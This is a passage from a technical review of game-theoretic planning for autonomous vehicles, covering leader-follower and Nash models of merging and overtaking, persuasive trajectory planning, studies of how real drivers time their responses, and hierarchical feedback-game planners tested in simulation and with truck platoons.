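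In simulations where the other cars followed the leader-follower model, the vehicle identified their roles correctly, merging ahead of three followers and behind three leaders. In other simulations, the cars used the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead. In one of these, all three cars kept a 1.5-second gap from the traffic in front, and none was yielding to the vehicle. The vehicle wrongly classified the second car as a follower because of its wide gap, but its prediction of the car's behavior was good enough for it to merge ahead safely.

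The only real traffic data came from US Highway 101, recorded between 7:50 and 8:20 in the morning. Liu and colleagues used their controller to drive each merging car, while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The controlled car merged successfully in 193 of 198 cases (97.5 per cent), ran out of lane in four and collided in one. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to uncertainty about the other drivers' intentions and to traffic too dense to leave a safe gap.

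This tests whether the autonomous vehicle can find a gap in traffic that can't respond to it. The recorded cars could not brake for the vehicle, so one collision in 198 merges may overstate the danger. But a human driver had merged successfully in each of these scenes, so the surrounding drivers may already have made room. The success rate does not show whether the vehicle could get a driver to yield.

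### Other ways to infer who leads

A driver's motion can be misleading evidence about the driver's role, and aggressive driving alone doesn't show who is leading. *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Khan and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) gives the example of a car that tailgates another. The tailgater is leading if the driver in front responds by speeding up or moving aside. But the driver in front may instead slow down, relying on the tailgater not to risk a crash, and is then the leader.

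Khan and Fridovich-Keil's method, the Stackelberg Leadership Filter, keeps many guesses about the state of the game and who is leading. For each guess, it solves a leader-follower game with that leader, and it gives more weight to guesses that match the observed motion. The solutions are feedback strategies rather than open-loop plans. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the filter first identified the front car as the leader, then the other car as it passed. Khan and Fridovich-Keil report that the results of their driving simulations match what people would expect from right of way. Unlike Liu and colleagues' controller, the filter allows leadership to change during the manoeuvre.

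A third car can also distort the estimate. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, a car stopped for another that had right of way. A third car, whose planner judged how cautious the others were but ignored right of way, took the stop as a sign of timidity and cut in ahead of the waiting car, which gave way and avoided a crash. A planner that treats each pair of cars separately could make the same mistake about a driver who is slowing for another car.

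In *TSC* (2026), a method for training several driving agents together, an agent treats a neighbour as its leader only if the predicted probability exceeds one half by a set margin. This avoids assigning a leader on weak evidence, but does not determine who goes first when the probabilities are nearly even.

### Changing the driver's role

In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, He, Dong and Li (2025) let the vehicle try to change the driver's role as well as estimate it. They assume that the driver also estimates the vehicle's role, by the same kind of update, and tends to take the opposite role. If the driver is leading but the vehicle's motion looks more like a leader's than a follower's, the driver switches to following with probability p at each update, where p represents how easily the driver can be influenced.

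The vehicle plans 5 seconds ahead in two stages. In the first, it assumes that the driver keeps the present role, which may be leader or follower. It then predicts what the driver will conclude from the vehicle's planned motion by the end of that stage, and how likely the driver is to switch roles. The driver may take either role in the second stage, which gives four branches. The vehicle chooses the plan with the highest expected reward across these branches, among plans with at most a 2 per cent probability of an unsafe state. Speeding up early can therefore raise a plan's expected reward by making the driver more likely to become a follower.

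He and colleagues tested the planner at a simulated intersection where the two cars' paths cross. The autonomous vehicle started 20 metres from the crossing point at 4 metres per second. The simulated driver started within 5 metres of the same distance, and the driver's speed varied by up to 1 metre per second. Whichever car first reached a line 6.5 metres before the crossing point had the right of way. When both cars used the ordinary leader-follower model, their starting roles almost entirely decided which arrived first. The vehicle arrived first in none of the 1,000 runs in which the driver began as leader, and in 97.9 per cent of the 1,000 runs in which the driver began as follower.

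With the persuasive planner, the results depended on the driver's actual willingness to switch and on the willingness that the planner assumed:

| Driver starts as | Actual p | Assumed p | Vehicle arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
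| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

None of these runs had a collision or a violation of the safety distance. The vehicle could greatly overestimate the driver's willingness and still usually go first. But when it assumed 0.95 instead of 0.98, it stopped persuading leading drivers altogether. He and colleagues attribute this to the 2 per cent safety limit. If the vehicle assigns equal probability to the driver leading and following, an assumed p of 0.95 leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that the driver is leading and will refuse to switch, which is over the limit. With 0.98, the chance is only 1 per cent. The planner therefore tries to persuade the driver only when it is almost certain to succeed.

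In the study by He and colleagues, the driver least willing to switch had a p of 0.30. If that driver reconsiders ten times on the way to the intersection, the chance of refusing every time is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The study did not include a driver with a p of 0, who never switches because they are distracted or determined to go first.

Suppose such a driver meets a vehicle that assumes p = 1. The vehicle speeds up because it predicts that the driver will give way at the end of the first stage. The driver doesn't, and the vehicle raises its estimate of the probability that the driver is leading. Its next plan still predicts a switch, because the assumed p is fixed and each plan starts as though the driver had not yet formed a view of the vehicle's role. The vehicle keeps going until a conflict would come before the next predicted switch. The safety limit forces it to brake only at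 that point, when it may already be moving too fast. At 8 metres per second, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 8 metres to stop, which is more than the distance from the line to the crossing point. If the vehicle can't stop in time, the result is the same as with two leaders in the merge table.

Two vehicles using this planner could have the same problem with each other, since each would expect the other to switch. One remedy would be to lower the assumed p after every refusal. A small reduction would probably be enough, because the table shows that the vehicle let every leading driver go first when the assumed p was 0.95.

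## How far real drivers behave as the models assume

A simulated driver switches roles or plays a best response because a researcher programmed it to, but real drivers may do neither. Evidence about real drivers comes from recordings of ordinary traffic and experiments with human participants.

### When each driver changes speed

We would expect one driver to act and the other to respond in a leader-follower game, and both to act at about the same time in a simultaneous-move game. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for both patterns in 11,879 interactions between pairs of cars from six sets of recorded traffic. These included 6,313 cases of one car following another, 3,296 merges, and 2,270 cases where the cars' paths crossed or met from different directions.

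An interaction here means that two cars were heading for the same space at nearly the same time, and that at least one of them departed from a constant speed by clearly more than was usual for it. For each car, the researchers calculated a reference speed, which is how fast it would go if it simply followed its route and slowed for bends and stop lines. A change of behaviour begins when the actual speed differs from the reference by more than 0.3 metres per second and stays that far off for at least 400 milliseconds. If all the changes by both cars fall within 400 milliseconds of each other, the event is concurrent. If they are further apart, it is sequential, and if only one car changes, it is one-sided. These are the results for merges:

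| Dataset | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | One-sided | Stable order, among sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 59% | 37% | 4% | 87% |
| highD | 63 | 44% | 48% | 8% | 97% |
| inD | 92 | 54% | 45% | 1% | 81% |
| rounD | 258 | 51% | 45% | 5% | 96% |
| Waymo | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 6% | 81% |
| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 9% | 92% |

Depending on the dataset and type of interaction, 34 to 59 per cent of events were concurrent and 34 to 55 per cent were sequential. The type of scene did not reliably predict which pattern occurred. When paths crossed, 34 per cent of events were concurrent in rounD, a set of roundabout recordings, compared with 55 per cent in nuPlan. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* recommends simultaneous-move models for merges and roundabouts, but sequential events were more common than concurrent ones when paths crossed in rounD.

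Between 80 and 100 per cent of the sequential events kept a stable order, which Li and colleagues take as support for leader-follower models. But the definition of stable is generous, because an event counts as stable unless the order reverses at least twice. An event in which each car changes speed only once is therefore always stable. The median event lasted 2.2 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the dataset, which leaves little time for two reversals.

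The researchers also checked whether, after one car changed speed, the other made a new change within 2 seconds. This happened in about 41 per cent of the pairs they could assess, averaged over the datasets. In the other 59 per cent, the second car had already changed its speed before the first one did, so the figure does not show that these drivers ignored the first car. The calculation leaves out cases with no response at all. The method also defines a response in one direction, from one car to the other. If the average includes both directions of each pair, even a perfect leader and follower would score only 50 per cent, because the leader always changes speed first.

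### Why timing does not identify the game

The two game models differ in what each player knows when choosing, which need not match the order in which the cars change speed. In Sadigh's leader-follower planner, the driver responds to the vehicle's whole plan, so the driver may start braking just as the vehicle starts to move over, and a recording would show the two actions as concurrent. Conversely, two drivers may choose without seeing each other's choice, but their actions would look sequential if one were slower to press the pedal. Two drivers may also brake together because of a third car ahead, without responding to each other.

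About 64 per cent of the responses that Li and colleagues detected came within the 400-millisecond tolerance, so a quick follower can look like a simultaneous player. The speed threshold can also make simultaneous players look sequential. If two drivers start braking at the same instant, one at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 0.5, the first passes the threshold of 0.3 metres per second after 0.1 seconds and the second after 0.6. The recorded gap of half a second exceeds the tolerance, so the event counts as sequential.

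Steering and signalling don't count as changes either. If a driver signals and edges towards the lane line at a steady speed, and the driver behind brakes to make room, the driver behind appears in the data to have acted first.

Li and colleagues accept that timing does not establish what drivers know, what they want or how they decide. Their results are evidence against using one order of play for all traffic, but to choose between models of how drivers decide, researchers have to compare each model's predictions with what drivers do.

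### Limited reasoning and noisy choice

Both game models assume that the driver finds the best response without error. Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, has two common ways to relax this assumption.

Level-k reasoning limits how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering the other player's reasons. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the continuous merge, if a level-0 driver does not give way, each level corresponds to a round of iterated best response, and a level-3 vehicle is already close to the Nash solution.

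In the four-cell merge, higher levels of reasoning do not change the outcome. If the level-0 driver holds speed, the level-1 vehicle waits, the level-2 driver holds speed, and so on. If the level-0 driver yields, every higher-level vehicle merges and every higher-level driver yields. The assumption about level 0 therefore determines who goes first, just as the choice of leader does in a Stackelberg game. If both players are at level 1 and each expects the other to go first, both wait.

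Quantal choice, the other approach, lets players make mistakes but makes a mistake less likely the more reward it loses them. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(λR), where R is the player's reward for it and λ is a precision parameter. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. Sadigh used the same rule to learn the driver's reward from recordings.

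If the vehicle in the four-cell merge has started to merge, the driver's payoff is 1 for yielding and −10 for holding speed. With λ = 0.1 the driver holds speed 25 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.5 only 0.4 per cent of the time. If the payoff for holding speed were 0 instead of −10, the driver with λ = 0.5 would hold speed 38 per cent of the time.

Researchers can combine quantal errors with level-k reasoning in a quantal level-k model, or with a Nash equilibrium in a noisy Nash model. In the noisy Nash model, drivers aim for the equilibrium but sometimes pick another action, and they are less likely to pick actions that would lose them more.

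### Fitting the models to drivers at intersections

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared 25 such models in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, using drone footage of a busy intersection with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada. The footage contains 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. They built 12,526 games from it, each centred on a car turning left or right and covering the next 5 seconds. In each game, drivers first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a path and speed.

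The models fall into three families. In the first, all drivers are at level 0. They consider only their own rewards and pick either the action with the best possible outcome or the one whose worst outcome is least bad. The second mixes level-0 and level-1 drivers, with a fitted split of about half and half. The third applies the noisy Nash model to the choice of manoeuvre. Within each family, the models differ in which paths a driver considers for each of the other cars: a single typical path, that path plus some random variations, or that path plus the most extreme ones the car could take.

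Noisy Nash models that included the extreme paths fitted best on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. One of them also had the highest precision, λ = 191, which means that a driver's choice falls short of the model's solution by about 0.005 on average, on a reward scale from −0.75 to 1. When Sarkar and Czarnecki held back a quarter of the data for testing, the noisy Nash models also predicted best, except for the version with only one typical path. That version predicted worse than all 24 other models.

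Noisy Nash models describe reasonably well how the drivers in this study chose manoeuvres. But the study did not include a leader-follower model, so it is not evidence that Nash describes drivers better than Stackelberg. The researchers also set the weights in the drivers' rewards by hand, so a model may fit badly because the weights are wrong.

Precision depended more on the traffic situation than on the choice of model. When the light had more than 10 seconds of green left, and traffic was moving and drivers had to deal with one another, mean precision was between 24 and 38 for every model. When the light was within 10 seconds of turning green, the range was 166 to 369, but a driver at a red light has little to decide, so high precision there is not very impressive. For drivers on aggressive paths, a level-0 model had the highest precision on average.

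A later study looked at encounters between two cars over several decisions. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, took 1,678 turns across oncoming traffic from the Waterloo data and from inD, which has recordings of German intersections. Each game lasted 6 seconds, with a decision every 2 seconds. They measured how often the drivers' observed behaviour was among the actions that each model allowed:

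| Model of the driver | Left turns, Waterloo | Right turns, Waterloo | Left turns, inD | Right turns, inD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait whenever waiting is safe enough | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Go whenever going is safe enough | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Quantal level-k, λ = 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Best response to the two simple rules | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, or anything safe enough | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
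| Equilibrium, or a similar manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |

The simple rule of waiting matched more behaviour than any of the strategic models. This is not very surprising, because turning drivers usually have to give way to oncoming traffic, and a game model can explain little when traffic rules already determine who goes first. A merge without a clear right of way would be a harder test for the waiting rule.

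The match rates also favour permissive models. The two simple rules together account for every observed decision, but only because one is biased towards waiting and the other towards going. The equilibrium model that allows anything safe enough achieved its high match rate mainly by assuming that drivers care very little about safety, with values between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test was stricter for the quantal models, which matched a decision only if they gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least one half.

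Sarkar and colleagues raise two objections that apply even when a model fits well. First, Nash, Stackelberg and level-k models all require the vehicle and the driver to agree on what kind of reasoning they are using, but real drivers reason in different ways. Second, a low value of the precision parameter can mean that a driver doesn't care which action to take, has conflicting goals, or is following a process that the model gets wrong. A planner that treats all of these as random error may wrongly expect a driver not to repeat a mistake.

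### People playing against adaptive machines

Recordings can't show what a driver would have done if the other car had responded differently. In an experiment, researchers can control one player's responses completely. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) did this in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, using an online task unrelated to driving. Participants moved a cursor left or right to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor position h and on a hidden number m, which a machine kept adjusting to reduce the value of its own cost function. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants.

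The person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's is m = h, so the Nash solution is h = m = −0.2. If the person leads, the solution is h = m = 0.2. The machine's cost is 0.02 in both cases, but the person's is 0.144 at the Nash solution and 0.080 when the person leads.

In each 40-second trial of the first experiment, the machine moved towards its best response at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting it stayed at −0.2, and people settled near the Nash solution. At the fastest setting it matched the cursor immediately, and people settled near the solution in which they lead.

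People did not need to know they were solving a leader's problem to reach this result. The length of the bar shows a person the cost of each cursor position. When the machine's action is fixed, the position with the lowest cost is a best response to that action. When the machine reacts at once, the cost already includes the effect of its reply, so a person who makes the bar as short as possible solves the leader's problem.

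Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift with 30 participants in each version of the task, including versions in which the cursor moved in two dimensions. When they changed the display to also show the cost of nearby cursor positions, the outcomes moved back towards Nash. The extra information probably misled people, because the display calculated those nearby costs as though the machine's action would stay the same.

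In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it and adjusted how it responded to them. The participants gained at the machine's expense. The third experiment had the opposite result. The machine followed a rule of the form m = Lh and changed the slope L between trials in whichever direction lowered its own cost. It started at L = 1, its best response. The theoretical optimum is L = 5/11, because a person facing that rule gets the shortest bar at h = 0, where the machine's cost is also zero. After ten rounds, the machine's costs were statistically indistinguishable from that minimum. People still chose well among the options they saw, but the machine's rule had changed those options.

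The most useful result for driving is that reaction speed can determine who leads. A vehicle that replans many times a second and always plays its best response resembles the fast machine, even if its designer intended a Nash solution. In the continuous merge, a driver who tried different values of b against such a vehicle would do best at the driver-led solution, b = 0.2.

It is much less certain that drivers would find that value. The participants had 20 to 40 seconds per trial, many trials, and a constant display of their cost. A merge takes a few seconds, the driver gets no such display, and a driver who experiments badly could crash. The researchers also prescribed the costs, so they did not measure what drivers want. It seems more plausible that drivers would learn this way over months of commuting among vehicles that all run the same planner. They might discover, for example, that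 a vehicle always backs off when a driver holds speed.

### Merging in a driving simulator

In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of people drove on two roads that joined at a single point, with each person in a pair driving one car. They saw the roads from above and controlled only the accelerator and brake. The cars started at about 10 metres per second and would collide if neither driver did anything. The instructions were to keep the initial speed but avoid a collision, and neither car had right of way. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting position and speed, ten times each, and 28 of the 990 trials ended in a collision.

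Plotted over time, the drivers' speeds formed straight lines with sharp corners, which means they held one acceleration for a while and then switched to another. Many driver models include a penalty on the squared difference between actual and desired speed, and a driver who minimised this continuously would produce smooth curves. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it no longer works. They advise caution in using game models to predict drivers' behaviour.

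The straight lines are good evidence against continuous optimisation but weaker evidence against reward maximisation in general, because a driver could optimise at a few moments and follow the resulting plan in between. The Nash controllers in the tests with model cars did something similar when they chose one acceleration to hold for 1.5 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may partly optimise when they make a new plan.

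Another result supports a common planning assumption. In five of the ten conditions with unequal starts, the same car went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. A car was more likely to go first if it was projected to be ahead at the merge point. When the projected positions were equal, the slower car usually went first because it was closer to the merge point when the drivers took control. In most trials without a collision, one driver sped up and the other slowed down as soon as they could, so they already agreed on the order.

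This suggests that drivers use the cars' positions to choose between the two equilibria of the four-cell merge, much as the rules for choosing a leader do. Individual differences mattered mainly when the starts were nearly equal. The researchers avoided most such starts, so the experiment may overstate how often drivers agree. Each participant also faced the same partner 110 times, so pairs may have developed habits that strangers on a highway would not share.

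Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, then fitted an alternative model to the same trials. Each simulated driver has a plan and a rough forecast of the other car's position based on that car's recent motion. The driver keeps to the plan until the estimated risk of a collision passes a personal threshold or has stayed low for long enough. The model does not use the other driver's reward. The simulated drivers had 29 collisions and the human drivers had 28. The average gap between the cars was 4.8 metres in the simulations and 4.5 metres in the human trials. The model also reproduced the straight-line speed patterns.

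The researchers present this as a model that does not assume rationality, although each plan still optimises comfort and speed. They set ten of its parameters by hand, including how far ahead the drivers plan, and fitted the risk thresholds to the same people whose behaviour the model reproduces. The results show that a model without any best response to the other player can produce realistic merges. A Nash or Stackelberg model might have done as well, but the researchers did not fit one to these trials.

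An experiment with a physical autonomous vehicle provides some support for game models. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that pedestrians' yielding followed the S-shaped curve predicted by Sequential Chicken, a game in which two road users approach the same point and repeatedly choose whether to give way. This may not apply to drivers, because pedestrians face different risks and can stop almost at once. Many simpler rules would also make people gradually more likely to yield as the danger grows.

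### How accurate the driver model needs to be

A planner may not need a correct account of how drivers think. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model should be accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether the interaction succeeds. For a car following another in its lane, they suggest that exactly how drivers perceive distance probably matters little, as long as the model's speeds and braking stay within normal human ranges. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes a similar point about forecasts, since people interact efficiently without predicting one another's paths as precisely as a machine can.

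On this view, the straight-line speed patterns matter little to a planner. Suppose an autonomous vehicle needs a driver to widen a gap by 4 metres within 4 seconds, and its model predicts steady braking at 0.5 metres per second squared. If the driver brakes in two blocks and the gap still opens in time, the error is harmless. But if the driver starts a second late and then brakes exactly as predicted, the gap widens by only 2.25 metres in that time. For this merge, the model has to predict correctly when the driver decides to act. Models based on a risk threshold and models that assume an immediate best response can differ most on this timing.

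Markkula and Dogar single out automated driving as an area where models of human behavior need to be particularly accurate. They warn that if a model never includes late reactions or hard braking, the vehicle will not be defensive enough. Average gaps and match rates are poor tests of whether a model captures such rare behavior. In the merge with a crash penalty of 1,000, merging became the wrong choice once about one driver in 500 failed to yield, and a model could miss that driver while matching the other 499.

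## Hierarchical planning: a long coarse game that guides a short detailed plan

In an open-loop plan, the driver responds to the vehicle's steering and braking seconds before they happen, so the plan doesn't fit a driver who decides late. A feedback game suits such a driver better, but it is too large to solve with a realistic model of both cars.

The usual method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the horizon and stores a value for every state the two cars might be in. With 50 grid points for each of the eight numbers in Sadigh's joint state, there are 50⁸ states, or about 3.9 × 10¹³. At 4 bytes per value, one player's values for a single time step would fill 156 terabytes.

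Fisac and colleagues replace this one game with two smaller problems. Their strategic level solves a feedback game over the next 5 seconds, using a very simple model of how cars move. Their tactical level plans only the next half-second of steering and acceleration, using a realistic model. The strategic game supplies the tactical plan's terminal value, an estimate of the reward still to come when the short plan ends. They reason that the exact response of the steering matters little over 5 seconds, and that the two players can't influence each other much in half a second.

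Fisac and colleagues designed the planner partly as a reply to models like Sadigh's, which they say treat the driver as a pure follower. Treating the driver this way reverses the roles in a pipeline planner, so the driver takes the vehicle's whole future path as fixed, makes room for it and never tries to change it. The driver would also have to see that path or predict it exactly, which Fisac and colleagues call "hardly realistic for anything other than very short planning horizons".

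### Solving the strategic game backwards

The strategic game takes place on a straight two-lane highway, where the driver travels at close to 30 metres per second and both cars point roughly along the road. Under these assumptions, four numbers can replace the eight: the distance between the cars along the road, the difference in their speeds, and each car's position across the road. Each car can also choose its sideways speed, up to 2.5 metres per second, without first turning. At that speed a lane change takes 1.5 seconds.

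Fisac and colleagues built two versions of the coarse game. In one, the driver always stays in the left lane, so three numbers describe the state, and a grid of 101 × 17 × 43 points has 73,831 states. In the other, the driver can change lanes, which adds a fourth number, and a coarser grid of 75 × 12 × 12 × 21 points has 226,800 states. One player's values for a time step now take up less than a megabyte.

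The game has half-second steps. At the end of the 5 seconds, the values V_A and V_H of every state are zero. The calculation then moves back one step at a time, and at step k it does the following for each state s:

1. For each pair of actions a_A and a_H, find the next state s′ and the driver's total reward, q_H = r_H(s, a_A, a_H) + V_H(s′, k + 1).
2. For each vehicle action, give every driver action a probability P(a_H | s, a_A) proportional to exp(λ q_H).
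3. Average the vehicle's reward over the driver's possible actions: q_A(a_A) = Σ P(a_H | s, a_A) [r_A(s, a_A, a_H) + V_A(s′, k + 1)].
4. Choose the vehicle action with the highest q_A. Store that value as V_A(s, k), and the driver's average reward under that action as V_H(s, k).

The second step is the quantal choice rule from the previous section, with the same precision parameter λ. Unlike in Sadigh's planner, the plan accounts for possible mistakes by the driver, which lowers the value of every state in which a mistake would be dangerous.

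This is still a leader-follower game, because the vehicle chooses a_A first and the driver chooses a_H in response. But the vehicle now commits to one action at a time, so the driver sees the current state and the vehicle's action for the present half-second, but not a plan for the following seconds.

A game with two steps shows the difference this makes. In the first step, the vehicle stays in its lane or edges over the line, and the driver brakes or holds speed. Braking opens a gap. The rewards for this step are, with the vehicle's first:

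| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle stays in its lane | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Vehicle edges over | 0, −1 | −4, −4 |

In the second step, merging into an open gap gives the vehicle a payoff of 3 and the driver a payoff of 0. Merging without a gap gives each of them -10, and not merging gives both 0.

In the second step, the vehicle will merge if there is a gap and not otherwise, so the driver loses nothing later by keeping the gap closed. If the vehicle stays in its lane in the first step, a driver who makes no mistakes holds speed and the vehicle gets 0. If the vehicle edges over, the same driver loses 4 by holding speed and only 1 by braking, so the driver brakes and the vehicle gets 3. The vehicle therefore edges over.

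An open-loop leader gains nothing by edging over. It can commit to staying in its lane and then merging, and a driver who knows this plan will brake before the merge to avoid a crash. The vehicle's predicted payoff is therefore 3. But a real driver doesn't know the plan, sees only a car keeping to its lane, and has no reason to slow down.

With λ = 1, the driver brakes 95 per cent of the time if the vehicle edges over and 27 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Edging over is then worth about 2.7 to the vehicle and staying in its lane about 0.8, so the vehicle still edges over.

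The feedback game requires the driver to observe less but reason more than the open-loop game does. The values V_H assume that the driver knows how the vehicle will act in every possible next state. Fisac and colleagues argue that people think a few seconds ahead in roughly this way, without considering the details of how the cars move. The drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' simulator, who held one acceleration for a while and then switched to another, may have been doing something simpler.

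### Using the values in a half-second plan

The vehicle never carries out the actions from the strategic game. The tactical level plans five steps of 0.1 seconds with a detailed model of both cars, and it maximises

R_A = Σ r_A(x(t), u_A(t), u_H(t)) + V_A(g(x(M)))

where the sum covers the half-second, x(M) is the state at its end, and g converts the eight numbers of that state into the three or four that the strategic table uses. Looking up a value takes almost no time, and the differences between neighbouring entries give the gradient that the optimiser needs.

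Suppose the vehicle is behind a slower car in the left lane. Staying there earns 5.0 over the next half-second, while starting to move right earns 4.6, because its reward function favors the left lane. If the end states have strategic values of 40 and 43 respectively, the totals are 45.0 and 47.6, so the vehicle moves right, whereas without the strategic values it would stay in the left lane.

The driver's short plan gets a strategic value in the same way. The tactical planner finds the two plans by iterated best response. It leaves out Sadigh's influence term, the part of the gradient that predicts how the driver's plan will change when the vehicle's plan does. The complete planner is therefore a Stackelberg game over 5 seconds on top of something close to a Nash game over half a second. Fisac and colleagues point out that other short-range planners could replace theirs, including ones that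 use learned predictions of the driver.

### Merging and overtaking with a simulated driver

The tests compared the half-second planner on its own with the same planner guided by strategic values. A short-range optimiser simulated the driver and correctly predicted the vehicle's movements for the next 0.5 seconds. In each case, the vehicle succeeded if it got in front of the driver.

| Test | Vehicle's starting position | Half-second planner alone | With strategic values |
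|---|---|---|---|
| Easy merge | Right lane, ahead of the driver | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Hard merge | Right lane, behind the driver | Passes but stays in the right lane | Passes and merges in front |
| Overtaking | Same lane, behind the driver | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Gets past the driver |

In the overtaking test, the two strategic tables led to different manoeuvres. With the table that kept the driver in the left lane, the vehicle moved right, passed and moved back. It reached 39.94 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), almost 5 metres per second above its own target speed. With the larger table, the vehicle first drove up close behind the driver, because the game predicted that this would give the driver a reason to move aside. If the driver didn't move aside, the vehicle changed lanes and passed on the right.

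Tailgating is the same kind of move as edging over the line in the two-step game. No one programmed it, but the designers gave the vehicle a target speed higher than the driver's and a reward for being ahead. Fisac and colleagues stress that solving the game need not make a vehicle aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the objective the designer chooses. That seems right, but their tests use only an assertive objective. The tests are also case studies without statistics, so they don't show how often the planner would fail.

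### Whether the horizon or the information structure made the difference

Strategic values extend how far ahead the vehicle looks and also replace an open-loop model of the interaction with a feedback one. Fisac and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by giving the tactical planner a 2-second horizon and no strategic values. They started its search from three paths, steering left, right and straight ahead, to make it less likely to miss a good plan. This version was too slow to run in real time, and horizons beyond 2 seconds were infeasible.

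The vehicle still failed to overtake. Against a driver who knew its plan, it accelerated, predicting that the driver would speed up to avoid a collision. The driver did, and the vehicle stayed behind. Adding the influence term made no difference. Against a driver who kept to 24 metres per second whatever happened, the vehicle kept predicting that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible, then had to brake abruptly.

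Fisac and colleagues conclude that the wrong information structure causes the poor performance. The test with the constant-speed driver supports this, because the planner repeatedly relied on a reaction that never came. The other test doesn't support it, because that driver had exactly the information the planner assumed. A simpler explanation is that a 2-second plan is too short. A vehicle that starts 15 metres behind and must be 15 metres ahead before moving back has to gain 30 metres, which takes 3 seconds even if it is 10 metres per second faster. The plan includes the cost of leaving the left lane but ends before the vehicle can return to it. A feedback game limited to 2 seconds would have been a better comparison.

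Later evidence suggests that looking further ahead can do harm when the model of the other cars is wrong. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested a planner that simulates several possible plans and scores the results. It reports that in highly interactive scenes the planner's performance fell once the simulations went beyond ten steps, and attributes this to predictions that kept the other cars on fixed paths. The planner also became more cautious as the simulations got longer. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) had a truck estimate terminal values by using a simple driving rule to simulate traffic beyond the end of its plan. For plans of two to five steps, extending that simulation from 10 to 20 steps raised collisions from 4 to 13 in 400 runs.

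Fisac and colleagues also tested the hierarchical planner with the influence term restored. In the hard merge, both versions of the vehicle now moved left before they had passed the driver and collided with the driver's car. The version that assumed the driver would stay in the left lane was similarly aggressive when overtaking. The term changed nothing in other situations and takes a lot of computation, so they left it out.

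They blame the collisions on the assumption that the driver can anticipate the vehicle's path. But the simulated driver correctly predicted the path for the next half-second, and the tactical plan is no longer than that. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe a leader's incentive to leave the braking to the follower, which may partly explain the collisions.

The last test varied λ, the planner's confidence in its model of the driver. The vehicle overtook at λ = 1 and stayed behind at values below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made a collision more likely. The two-step game behaves similarly. At λ = 0.3, the vehicle's expected reward is about 1.0 for edging over and 1.3 for staying in its lane, so it stays. The two thresholds are close by coincidence, since the effect of λ depends on the scale of the driver's rewards. A designer therefore can't copy a safe value of λ from one planner to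 another and has to fit it to observed driving.

### A human driver and four trucks

In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues tested the approach with a person driving the other car. Four trucks follow one another closely, with a preferred gap of 9 metres, to reduce air resistance. A driver overtaking them might want to cut in. The trucks should make room if the driver is in danger but otherwise discourage the driver from cutting in, since an extra car in the platoon wastes fuel.

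Only the truck closest behind the car plays the game. The levels have the same lengths as before, half a second and 5 seconds, but the strategic game has two tables. One covers a car travelling in the left lane and has 145,509 states, and the other covers a car next to a gap and has 221,728. The calculation switches between them as the car slows beside a gap or moves away from it. At the tactical level, the truck solves a leader-follower problem like Sadigh's. The researchers justify this choice by the short horizon.

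The planner can also account for an oncoming car without adding it to the state. When it predicts a head-on collision within the strategic horizon, it shortens the horizon to end at that moment and heavily penalizes any final state in which the driver is still in the left lane. For example, if the oncoming car is 3.5 seconds away, the truck combines its half-second plan with the values of a 3-second game.

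The driver controlled the car by keyboard in a simulator and saw a 5-second countdown before an oncoming car or an exit ramp appeared. With an oncoming car, the truck guided by strategic values braked early and opened a wide gap. A truck with only the half-second planner began to brake only once the car was already moving over, about 2 seconds before the countdown ended. In a harder run, where the driver had to brake heavily to reach the gap, that truck almost hit the car. When an exit was approaching, the truck with strategic values closed the gap slightly. If the driver moved in anyway, both trucks made room.

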